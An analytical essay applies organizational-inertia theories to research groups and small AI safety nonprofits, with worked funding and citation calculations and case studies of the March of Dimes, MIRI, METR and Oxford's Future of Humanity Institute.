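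### Donors instead of customers

Customers usually leave a few at a time, whereas a donor can remove a third of a group's budget with a single decision. Suppose a group wants to change the problem it works on, and each funder independently has an 80 per cent chance of continuing to support it.

| Outcome for the group | One funder | Five equal funders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps all its income | 80% | 33% |
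| Loses at least 40 per cent | 20% | 26% |
| Loses at least 60 per cent | 20% | 6% |
| Loses everything | 20% | 0.03% |

If a research group has one funder, its leader needs only one person's agreement to make a core change, but the group closes if that person refuses. A group with five funders will probably lose some money by making the change, but it will almost certainly survive. Concentrated funding should therefore make core change easier to arrange but riskier. However, funders talk to one another, so five of them may behave more like one.

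Grants also have end dates. A group that has promised three years of work on one problem has little freedom to change direction until the grant runs out, when it has to write a new proposal anyway. Inertia should therefore be strong between renewals and weaker around them. A long grant can also protect a group while it reorganizes, which Hannan and Freeman considered the most dangerous period.

Comparing universities gives a rough idea of how much the source of money matters. The American liberal arts colleges that added vocational courses depended on fee-paying students whose preferences were changing. In *Homeostasis Under Technological Transition*, Paz (2026) found that the ranking of degree programmes by number of new students at a large Argentine public university hardly changed from 1980 to 2019, and that computing degrees grew only long after computers had spread. Early dropout responded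 sooner than enrolment. Paz attributes the stability partly to national rules that fix minimum teaching hours and practical training in engineering. The comparison is weak evidence about research, because it concerns what students chose to study, and a programme can keep its rank while its professors take up new problems.

### Judging the work and sharing the cause

Research produces mainly information, so if Hannan and Freeman are right, its donors should demand a great deal of accountability. A donor who cannot tell whether a line of research was well chosen can still ask for a plan, a budget and a list of publications. Once a group has described its method in a proposal, it has to explain any change to that method, which should strengthen inertia.

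However, the same difficulty weakens selection, because ineffective groups will survive if donors cannot distinguish good results from bad ones. Selection may then favour groups that report reliably over groups that discover things reliably. A group could change its questions substantially while submitting the same kind of report. It could also pursue a dead end for years without a warning as clear as Smith Corona's falling typewriter sales.

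A donor pays for a group's stated goal, whereas someone buying a photocopier need not care about the manufacturer's. This should make a donor-funded group slower than a firm to change its cause, but it may make the group quicker to change its methods. Someone who gives money to end malaria has reason to welcome a group's switch from a failing vaccine to bed nets, whereas Kodak's film customers had no reason to want Kodak to leave the film business. But a donor who chose the group for its skill with vaccines may think a different group should distribute the bed nets.

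Staff who value the cause above their employer should react similarly. They may demand a change of method that the group's leaders resist, and some would rather see the group close than carry on uselessly. If the group switched to heart disease, many would probably leave, as long-serving employees did when the Stanford firms changed their employment blueprints. But commitment to a cause does not make people impartial about methods. A scientist who has spent ten years on malaria vaccines may sincerely believe vaccines are the best hope.

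The evidence for these predictions is thin, although the results for the Toronto voluntary organizations suggest that losing a backer is more dangerous than revising a purpose.

### A charity that achieved its goal

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis is the best-known case of a research funder changing its goal. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers collected small gifts across the United States in an appeal called the March of Dimes. The money paid for research and patient care. News came in April 1955 that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had supported, worked.

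David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied the foundation's volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. According to *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation had to consider what would happen to volunteers' energy and devotion once they had done their job. Sills published before anyone knew the answer, so hindsight could not have shaped his description. On 22 July 1958 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, announced that its new mission was to prevent birth defects.

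Goals are supposed to be the hardest feature to change, but this one was easier to replace. The foundation had kept its promise to donors, so they could hardly accuse it of abandoning polio, and it kept paying for the care of people the disease had already disabled. Keeping the old goal would also have left it with less and less to do.

The other core features could stay much as they were. O'Connor remained in charge, the foundation still gave grants to scientists, and volunteers still collected money every January. By the cascade test this was a modest change, because the new purpose required few adjustments from the volunteers. The foundation could pay different researchers instead of retraining the ones it already funded. Because its income came from many small gifts, no single donor could veto the decision.

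The new goal also resembled the old one. The March of Dimes's own history describes the choice as a continued focus on disabling conditions of infancy and childhood. The name of the appeal had never mentioned polio, so people could keep giving to the March of Dimes without deciding whether it was still the same organization. The foundation officially adopted the name in 1979, according to an archived March of Dimes page.

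The history also says that O'Connor had been preparing the move for five years, or since 1953, before the vaccine was shown to work. But in April 1955 he told reporters that the foundation was considering mental health. He may well have planned early for the foundation's work after polio, but he does not seem to have chosen birth defects until later.

The March of Dimes case suggests that a fundraising charity's way of raising money can outlast its purpose. That reverses Hannan and Freeman's ranking, in which marketing strategy is the least resistant to change of the four core features. A defender of the ranking could reply that the goal was always to protect children from disabling disease and that only the target changed. The foundation has since changed its target again, while staying in child health, with a campaign against premature birth that it dates from 2003.

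The foundation's survival is also a limited kind of success, because the approach that had defeated polio suited birth defects less well. Polio is one disease, which a vaccine can prevent, while "birth defects" covers many disorders with different causes. Few research groups will finish their work as clearly as the foundation did, and most have to consider changing direction while their original problem remains unsolved.

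### What it costs researchers to change subject

To change topic, a group whose own staff do the research has to hire new people or ask the existing ones to move. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*), Hill and colleagues (2025) used millions of scientific papers and patents to measure what happens when researchers move. For papers, they measured how far an author had moved by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the author's earlier papers cited. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 when the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 when the lists have no journals in common.

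Suppose a scientist's earlier papers cite an immunology journal 30 times and a virology journal 40 times, and a new paper cites the immunology journal 15 times and a statistics journal 20 times. Treated as vectors, the two lists of citation counts have lengths 50 and 25. Their similarity is therefore (30 × 15) / (50 × 25) = 0.36, and the distance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. Of the 2020 papers closest to the author's previous work, 7.4 per cent were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest away. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also appeared when unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas, so it does not arise only because struggling researchers are more likely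 to choose to move.

Other studies also find that specialization benefits scientists, at least early in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same biomedical researchers at different times. A one-standard-deviation increase in specialization was associated with about 26 per cent more citations per paper, and the benefit shrank as careers advanced. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first twelve years and more than average afterwards. Senior scientists may be better at switching, or success may give them the money and assistants to do it.

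*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that the penalty for changing fields can begin with doctoral admissions, where people applying outside their original discipline were at a disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline reduced the admissions penalty by about three quarters. If the same applies to established researchers, a group entering a new field would benefit from recruiting someone already trusted in that field.

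Citations measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper. A paper may attract few citations because readers in the new field don't know the author, or because it steers others away from a bad idea, even if that saves years of work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper, raised further concerns, including the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and too little exploration of the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals in place of fields. A scientist who keeps working on one problem as its literature moves to new journals will seem to have pivoted, while one who changes problems but still cites the same general journals will not.

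Even an accurately measured penalty would not show that researchers should stay where they are. Suppose 200 people work on an established problem, where one more paper adds 1 unit of useful knowledge, and five work on a neglected problem, where an expert's next paper would add 4. A newcomer who is 40 per cent as effective as an expert would add 1.6 units there, more than the 1 unit they would add by staying. The move benefits the field, but the newcomer may lose citations and, as a result, a promotion or the next grant.

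The calculation changes if the newcomer takes up the experts' time. If training one newcomer prevents an expert from writing one paper, the field loses 4 units to gain 1.6, at least until the newcomer has written several more papers. A funder can account for such long-term effects by protecting researchers' salaries while they learn, but one that judges every grant by citations will discourage moves that would benefit the field.

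### Established and new scientific teams

Researchers can also keep their subject and change how they divide the work. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied whether scientific teams did so after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They start from the premise that a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, can supply some of the help a colleague used to give. A team adds people to a task until the next person's contribution is no longer worth the extra coordination, so if the software reduces the value of that contribution, fewer people should share each task.

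One argument, which cites Hannan and Freeman, is that an established team will reorganize only if it gains more than it loses by renegotiating duties and credit. For instance, a third author might improve a draft by 5 units, with 3 units lost to discussion. If a language model reduces the improvement to 2, a new team will do better to begin with two authors. An established team of three would gain 1 unit per paper by dropping the third. If the team loses 4 units by renegotiating, the change is worthwhile only if it expects to write more than four further papers.

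Bianchini and Coroama tested this on 117,211 papers that the journal PLOS ONE published between 2018 and 2025, all of which list what each author did. They grouped 14 roles into six tasks, and called a team established if exactly the same set of authors had published together before. In new teams, the share of authors credited with writing was 3.0 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, and the share credited with ideas and methods was 2.7 points lower. In established teams, the share credited with each of the six tasks did not depart significantly from its earlier trend.

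Their comparison of average levels before and after the end of 2022 gives less clear results. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of a team's authors credited with each task, adjusted for team size, field and experience.

| Task | Established teams | New teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas and methods | +0.1 | −2.0 |
| Carrying out the research | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| Writing | +1.2 | −0.2 |
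| Coordination | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Data and coding | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Funding and resources | −0.2 | −0.9 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since new teams changed and established ones did not. In writing, however, the established teams changed more, by involving a larger share of their members. In coordination, the two kinds of team changed by about the same amount in opposite directions. Inertia does not explain these last two results well.

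Shared history did not have a consistent effect either. Bianchini and Coroama count a team of three as new even if its members had previously published with a fourth person, so some new teams may already have had settled habits. When they grouped new teams by the share of members who had worked together before, participation in writing fell below its earlier trend in every group they examined, including teams where between half and three quarters of the members had done so. If established habits were the main obstacle, those teams should have changed less.

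The study also has no comparison group without access to language models, so something else that changed after 2022 could be responsible. It could not follow the same teams over time, because only 213 published in the journal in both periods. It did not measure whether the teams that reorganized did better research, so the established teams may have been right to keep their arrangements.

Who drafts a paper is also a peripheral matter, so the results concern working habits more than goals. They also fit the founding view, in which a new team reflects the conditions at the time it forms. On that view, a research group that assembles a new team for each project could change how it works even if its existing teams never did.

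## What the theories predict for small AI safety research organizations

AI safety research tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, for instance by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or by finding ways to train it to do what people intend. Small organizations that do this research combine conditions that theories of inertia mostly treat separately. They are usually young, many depend on donations, and people often join them because they believe in the cause.

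### A field of small, young groups

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about 70 organizations that have done technical research on AI safety. In September 2025, 67 of them were active, with about 600 full-time staff. The number of technical organizations had been growing by about 24 per cent a year. Nearly 50 organizations, with about 500 staff, worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

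More than half of the technical organizations have five people or fewer, and only 15 have twelve or more. The largest, the British government's AI Security Institute, has 50. Nearly two thirds opened in 2022 or later. The sizes are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, according to the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. One centre is listed with 10 staff, but a member put the number at about 18. The list probably misses many Chinese groups, and it mixes independent nonprofits with company teams, university groups and start-ups. Five entries have only one full-time person, so they would probably not survive that person's departure and are not organizations in this report's sense.

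New organizations seem to bring in new topics. The table's three evaluations organizations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, were all founded in 2023. Six of the ten organizations that study the inner workings of models were founded in 2024. Hannan and Freeman expected this pattern where new organizations can be founded quickly. However, the table lists only each organization's current topic, so we can't tell from it how many older organizations changed topics.

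The table omits funding sources, but organizations' own reports show how concentrated funding can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had received about $6.4 million by December 2020, roughly two thirds of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Large sums can also arrive suddenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. METR says AI companies also give it access to their models, so it depends on the firms it assesses as well as on donors.

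### A twelve-person nonprofit

Suppose a nonprofit opened in 2022 to detect when an AI model is deceiving its users, by examining the model's internal calculations. It has a founder who directs it, eight researchers she hired for their skill with this method, two engineers and an office manager. One donor supplies 70 per cent of its budget through a grant that ends in fourteen months.

A group's research agenda consists of the problem it works on, its favoured method, and its reasons for expecting that method to succeed. The nonprofit's agenda becomes less promising when another laboratory finds that the method works on small models but fails on the largest ones. The nonprofit could then apply the method to a different problem, look for another way to detect deception, or give up both the method and the problem. The table gives the six views' predictions, and its last column marks where they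 conflict.

| View | Will it attempt a change? | Who starts it? | How fast? | Main danger | Conflicts with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Probably, because it is small | The founder | Weeks, if she decides alone | The group closes while reorganizing | Founding and identity, on whether small groups turn quickly |
| Capability | Yes, if its researchers can reuse their method | The researchers | Slowly, while people learn | The new research is poor | Identity, on what the group keeps |
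| Founding | Unlikely while the founder stays | A successor | Over years | Long-serving staff resign | Selection, on the founder's role |
| Identity | Yes if members define the group by its cause, no if by its method | Someone who can present the change as continuity | Slowly, unless the old description still fits | Staff or donors feel betrayed | Selection, on speed; capability, on what the group keeps |
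| Episodic | Not until a shock or a new leader | The new leader | Little for years, then everything within months | Too much changes at once | Adaptation, on pace |
| Adaptation | Yes, if it regularly reviews its agenda | People assigned to test alternatives | In small, regular steps | The group has practised a different kind of change | Episodic, on pace; selection, on danger |

The most important conflict is that small size should make change quick, while commitment and specialized hiring should make it slow. Hannan and Freeman exempted groups that simply extend a leader's will from their theory of inertia, but they also expected moral opposition to redesign. If the researchers think their method could prevent a catastrophe, some of them will regard dropping it as irresponsible. Four resignations would remove a third of a 12-person nonprofit's staff, but only about 0.3% of a 1,200-person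 company's.

Part of the conflict disappears if we time the decision separately from its implementation. The founder can announce a new agenda within a day because only eleven people have to hear about it, but she can't retrain eight researchers or make the donor want to fund something else that quickly. Small size shortens the decision, while hiring and commitment mostly lengthen the implementation. Anyone studying such groups would therefore need the date of the decision and the date of the first good result under the new agenda.

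The conflict remains if the founder herself is committed to the method. She has the authority to change the agenda in a week, but she can also keep it for years because nobody in the nonprofit can easily overrule her. At Polaroid, senior managers' beliefs prevailed over those of the digital imaging group, but the company was at least large enough to have such a group. A group of twelve with one agenda may have nobody whose job is to work on an alternative.

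The views also differ on whether the nonprofit will keep its method or its problem. According to the capability view, it should find it easier to keep the method and apply it to another problem, such as checking whether a model has hidden knowledge about weapons, because the researchers could still use what they know. If members define the group by its cause, the identity view predicts that they will keep the problem and look for another method. An outsider can test these predictions by reading the group's next three papers.

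Under the adaptation view, the nonprofit should test alternatives continuously. Assigning two researchers to this would take up a quarter of its research staff, which is a lot to commit before anything has gone wrong. Without them, the nonprofit will have to improvise when it needs to change, and the result may look like the sudden upheaval that the episodic view describes simply because nobody prepared for it.

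### Three doublings in a year

Hannan and Freeman measured inertia against the environment, so whether a twelve-month change of agenda is slow depends on how fast AI is changing. One measure of that speed is METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve to show how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

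In 2026 the AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*) and Claude's developer, Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*), both estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the nonprofit spends two months debating its agenda, four persuading its donor, and six hiring and learning, task length at that rate will double three times, an eightfold increase, before the new research starts. If the best model had a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks when the debate began, its successor would have the same success rate on sixteen-hour tasks by the time the research started.

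The result depends heavily on the trend chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, while *METR Time Horizons* estimates a tenfold increase a year from more recent data and forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

| Growth in task length while the nonprofit changes | Change takes 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 196 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times | 13 times |
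| Doubling every four months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Tenfold every year | 1.8 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If a new group of three researchers with a grant can start work on the new problem within four months, AI task length doubles once while they prepare. The nonprofit, which needs a year, could start eight months after them. By Hannan and Freeman's comparison, that delay makes the nonprofit inert, even though a year would be quick for a university.

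Task length is only a rough measure of the nonprofit's environment. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The required reliability matters as well. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p is

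h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of sixteen hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only four. The two horizons grow at the same rate only if β stays the same. METR also had to correct a statistical mistake in these estimates in March 2026, and since May it has warned that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

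More fundamentally, longer tasks do not affect every agenda. A mathematical theory of how agents make decisions might be as useful after three doublings as before, but a method for checking a model's short answers could lose most of its value as soon as models start working unsupervised for days. One result about large models, which could have come in any month, hurt the invented nonprofit. Its donors' priorities and the law also change at their own pace. The eightfold figure is a reason to expect agendas to go out of date quickly, but no particular group can use it to work out how often to change.

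### MIRI gives up a research programme

MIRI has been unusually open about its changes of direction. In 2017 it began a research programme to find ways to build AI on principles that people could understand and direct, instead of gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small adjustments. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later MIRI reported that its executive director, Nate Soares, believed the project had "at this point, largely failed".

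Soares explained that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, had enough hope left in the programme to make it their main effort. One reason was its pace, since he thought the field was working to a deadline and should abandon projects that moved too slowly. Some staff left because MIRI was turning away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme or explored something else.

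MIRI then spent more than two years looking for a better plan. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. During 2023 it moved towards policy and communications, and in 2024 it published its new strategy, which was to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans (MIRI, 2024). It expected this work to take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public's reaction to ChatGPT and later systems had made political action look more likely. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) notes that Malo Bourgon, previously the chief operating officer, became its leader at the same time.

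Gioia and colleagues' version of the identity view, in which a label survives while its meaning shifts, explains this change best. MIRI says its goal has always been to make the long-term future go well. With that stated goal, it tried to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI from 2000, turned to the safety problem around 2003, built communities from about 2006, and did mathematical research from 2013 and more engineering-heavy research from 2017. It also wrote that it wanted to keep its identity small so that it could drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. Its goal is broad enough to cover both speeding up AI and halting it, so MIRI could change its method and keep its cause, as the identity view predicts for a group whose members define it by a cause.

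The founding view fits MIRI poorly, because Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute and was still there, was one of the two people whose loss of hope ended the 2017 programme. The capability view explains the departures, but it doesn't explain why a research institute moved into policy, where it had little experience. One staff member objected on roughly these grounds in a note attached to the 2024 announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, but MIRI made the change anyway.

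The episodic view partly fits MIRI's change. An outside shock and a new chief executive came close together, as they often do before a core change, but the new chief executive, Bourgon, came from inside MIRI, and the organization had been searching for a new direction since 2020. The search lasted about three years, which is long for an upheaval. AI task length doubles between five and six times in that period, at the slower doubling time of 196 days. MIRI had changed course several times before, but that experience did not make it change quickly.

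MIRI has survived, so the danger in Theorem 4 has not yet materialized. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 probably helped. They let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, so it could change its purpose without first asking the public to fund the new one. That protection was running out in late 2025, when MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It did not know how many past funders would support its communications and governance work. MIRI therefore did not test whether donors would support its new purpose until about two years after the change, and a study that ended in 2024 would have missed that test.

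*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI twice in its table, as a technical organization that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy group founded the same year. A reader who took the table literally would conclude that selection had replaced an old research institute with a new advocacy group, when the same organization had changed itself.

### METR outgrows its first home and its tests

METR began as a team evaluating AI models for dangerous abilities inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. METR announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and it became a separate nonprofit that December. It described its time at the center as an incubation period. By 2025 METR had about 31 staff, and the center, which does theoretical research, had about four.

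Separating the two avoided a difficult change for both. The center did not have to become a testing organization, and the evaluators did not have to compete with the theorists for money. The separation resembles the adaptation view's advice to keep new work apart, except that O'Reilly and Tushman wanted the new unit and the old business to share senior leaders. It also fits the selection view's claim that new organizations bring in much of the change in a population. But METR started with a staff, a method and a reputation, so it had already solved some of the problems that make new organizations fragile. Neither organization had to change its core, so the separation doesn't test Theorem 4.

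METR has had trouble keeping the tasks behind its main measure, the time horizon, hard enough for new models. It introduced the measure in March 2025. By November, it was reporting that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less and that the newest models could already complete many of them. It released a larger set with longer tasks in January 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even that set as "nearly saturated", meaning that models were succeeding at almost everything in it.

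Ten months passed between the two versions, long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow nearly sixfold if it doubles every four months. METR invented the measure and was watching the trend more closely than almost anyone, but still fell behind it. This is inertia in Hannan and Freeman's relative sense. There is no sign that staff overlooked the problem or defended the old tasks.

Outside critics asked in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* why METR, given its funding, had not simply added more tasks lasting from sixteen hours to five days. Long tasks are expensive because METR normally pays skilled people to complete them first. Having three experts each attempt twenty forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and models would keep improving in the meantime. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee,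 expected time horizons of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 and doubted that the team could keep producing suitable software tasks until then.

Meanwhile, in late 2025, METR added a programme to assess the risks from whole companies, and it planned to study how models are likely to behave as well as what they can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that assessing a company at intervals was much more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. It also hired operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer.

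This fits the adaptation view, especially Brown and Eisenhardt's account of firms that start the next project before the last one is finished. The capability view is partly right too, because METR moved into nearby work that could use its existing skills and contacts. METR shows no sign of the long pause and short upheaval that the episodic view predicts. Its continued investment in longer tasks could be a competency trap, or it could be the right choice, since there may be no better measure. METR is a weaker test than MIRI because it kept its goal of evaluating AI for outsiders, and new funding let it add methods without cutting much.

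### An institute that lost its host

The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford studied AI and other threats to humanity's future from 2005 until April 2024. According to the closing notice on its website, the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, barred it from fundraising or hiring starting in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

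None of the six views explains this closure well. The institute was not attempting a new agenda, so reorganization did not cause the closure. At nineteen, it was among the oldest organizations in the field, so newness is an unlikely cause. The closest fit is the selection view's basic premise that an organization survives only while others keep supplying what it needs. Evidence from the Toronto voluntary organizations that changed sponsors also supports this premise. A university department is especially hard to replace as a sponsor because it employs the staff and controls their contracts.

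The institute's notice also gives only one side, and the faculty may have had reasons it does not mention. A reader would need the university's account to judge whether the institute's habits, some of which may have dated from its founding, contributed to the dispute. If they did, the founding view would be partly right. The case also shows that the twelve-person nonprofit could close even if its research agenda were doing well.

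### Counting closures

All three accounts rest mainly on what the organizations wrote about themselves, often for potential donors. MIRI kept most of its 2017 programme private, so outsiders cannot judge how promising it was when its leaders gave up on it. Even Soares, who was in charge, was unsure whether the idea was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had carried out the research badly. The first explanation concerns the agenda and the last concerns the group's capability, so readers cannot tell how far the capability view applies, even if his account is honest.

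Organizations that failed early are the least likely to have left such accounts. The table of technical organizations lists three closures, all in 2024, including MIRI's change of direction. By 2025 the organizations had existed for a combined total of about 277 years, so the recorded closure rate is about 1 per cent a year, compared with roughly 10 per cent for British businesses. The true rate is probably higher, because a search in 2025 will mostly find organizations that still had a website, though AI safety groups may really close this rarely while donations are growing. The table counts Redwood Research and Conjecture as survivors, although both have changed their agendas, and omits Ought, which turned its main product into a separate company.

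A standard formula shows how far this is from a test of Theorem 4. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

closures = 7.85 / (s · (1 − s) · (ln R)²)

where s is the share of organizations that changed their core and R is the factor by which changing multiplies the death rate. If half of them changed and the death rate doubled, this gives 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.48), or about 65 closures.

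| Closures needed | Half of the organizations changed | A fifth changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing doubles the death rate | 65 | 102 |
| Changing triples it | 26 | 41 |

If the 67 active technical organizations closed at the British rate and each was replaced, about seven would close a year, and it would take nearly ten years to reach 65 closures. At the recorded rate of 1 per cent, it would take nearly a century. Including the policy and advocacy groups would shorten the wait but would mix organizations that do very different work. The formula also assumes that groups in trouble are no more likely than others to change.

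Researchers don't have to wait for groups to close before studying whether they attempt changes and complete them. Grant proposals would be a good source because they record a group's agenda before anyone knows how it will turn out. A funder could compare each group's proposals over several years and interview the group's leaders between proposals. Tracking groups from their first grant would include those that close before anyone adds them to a list.
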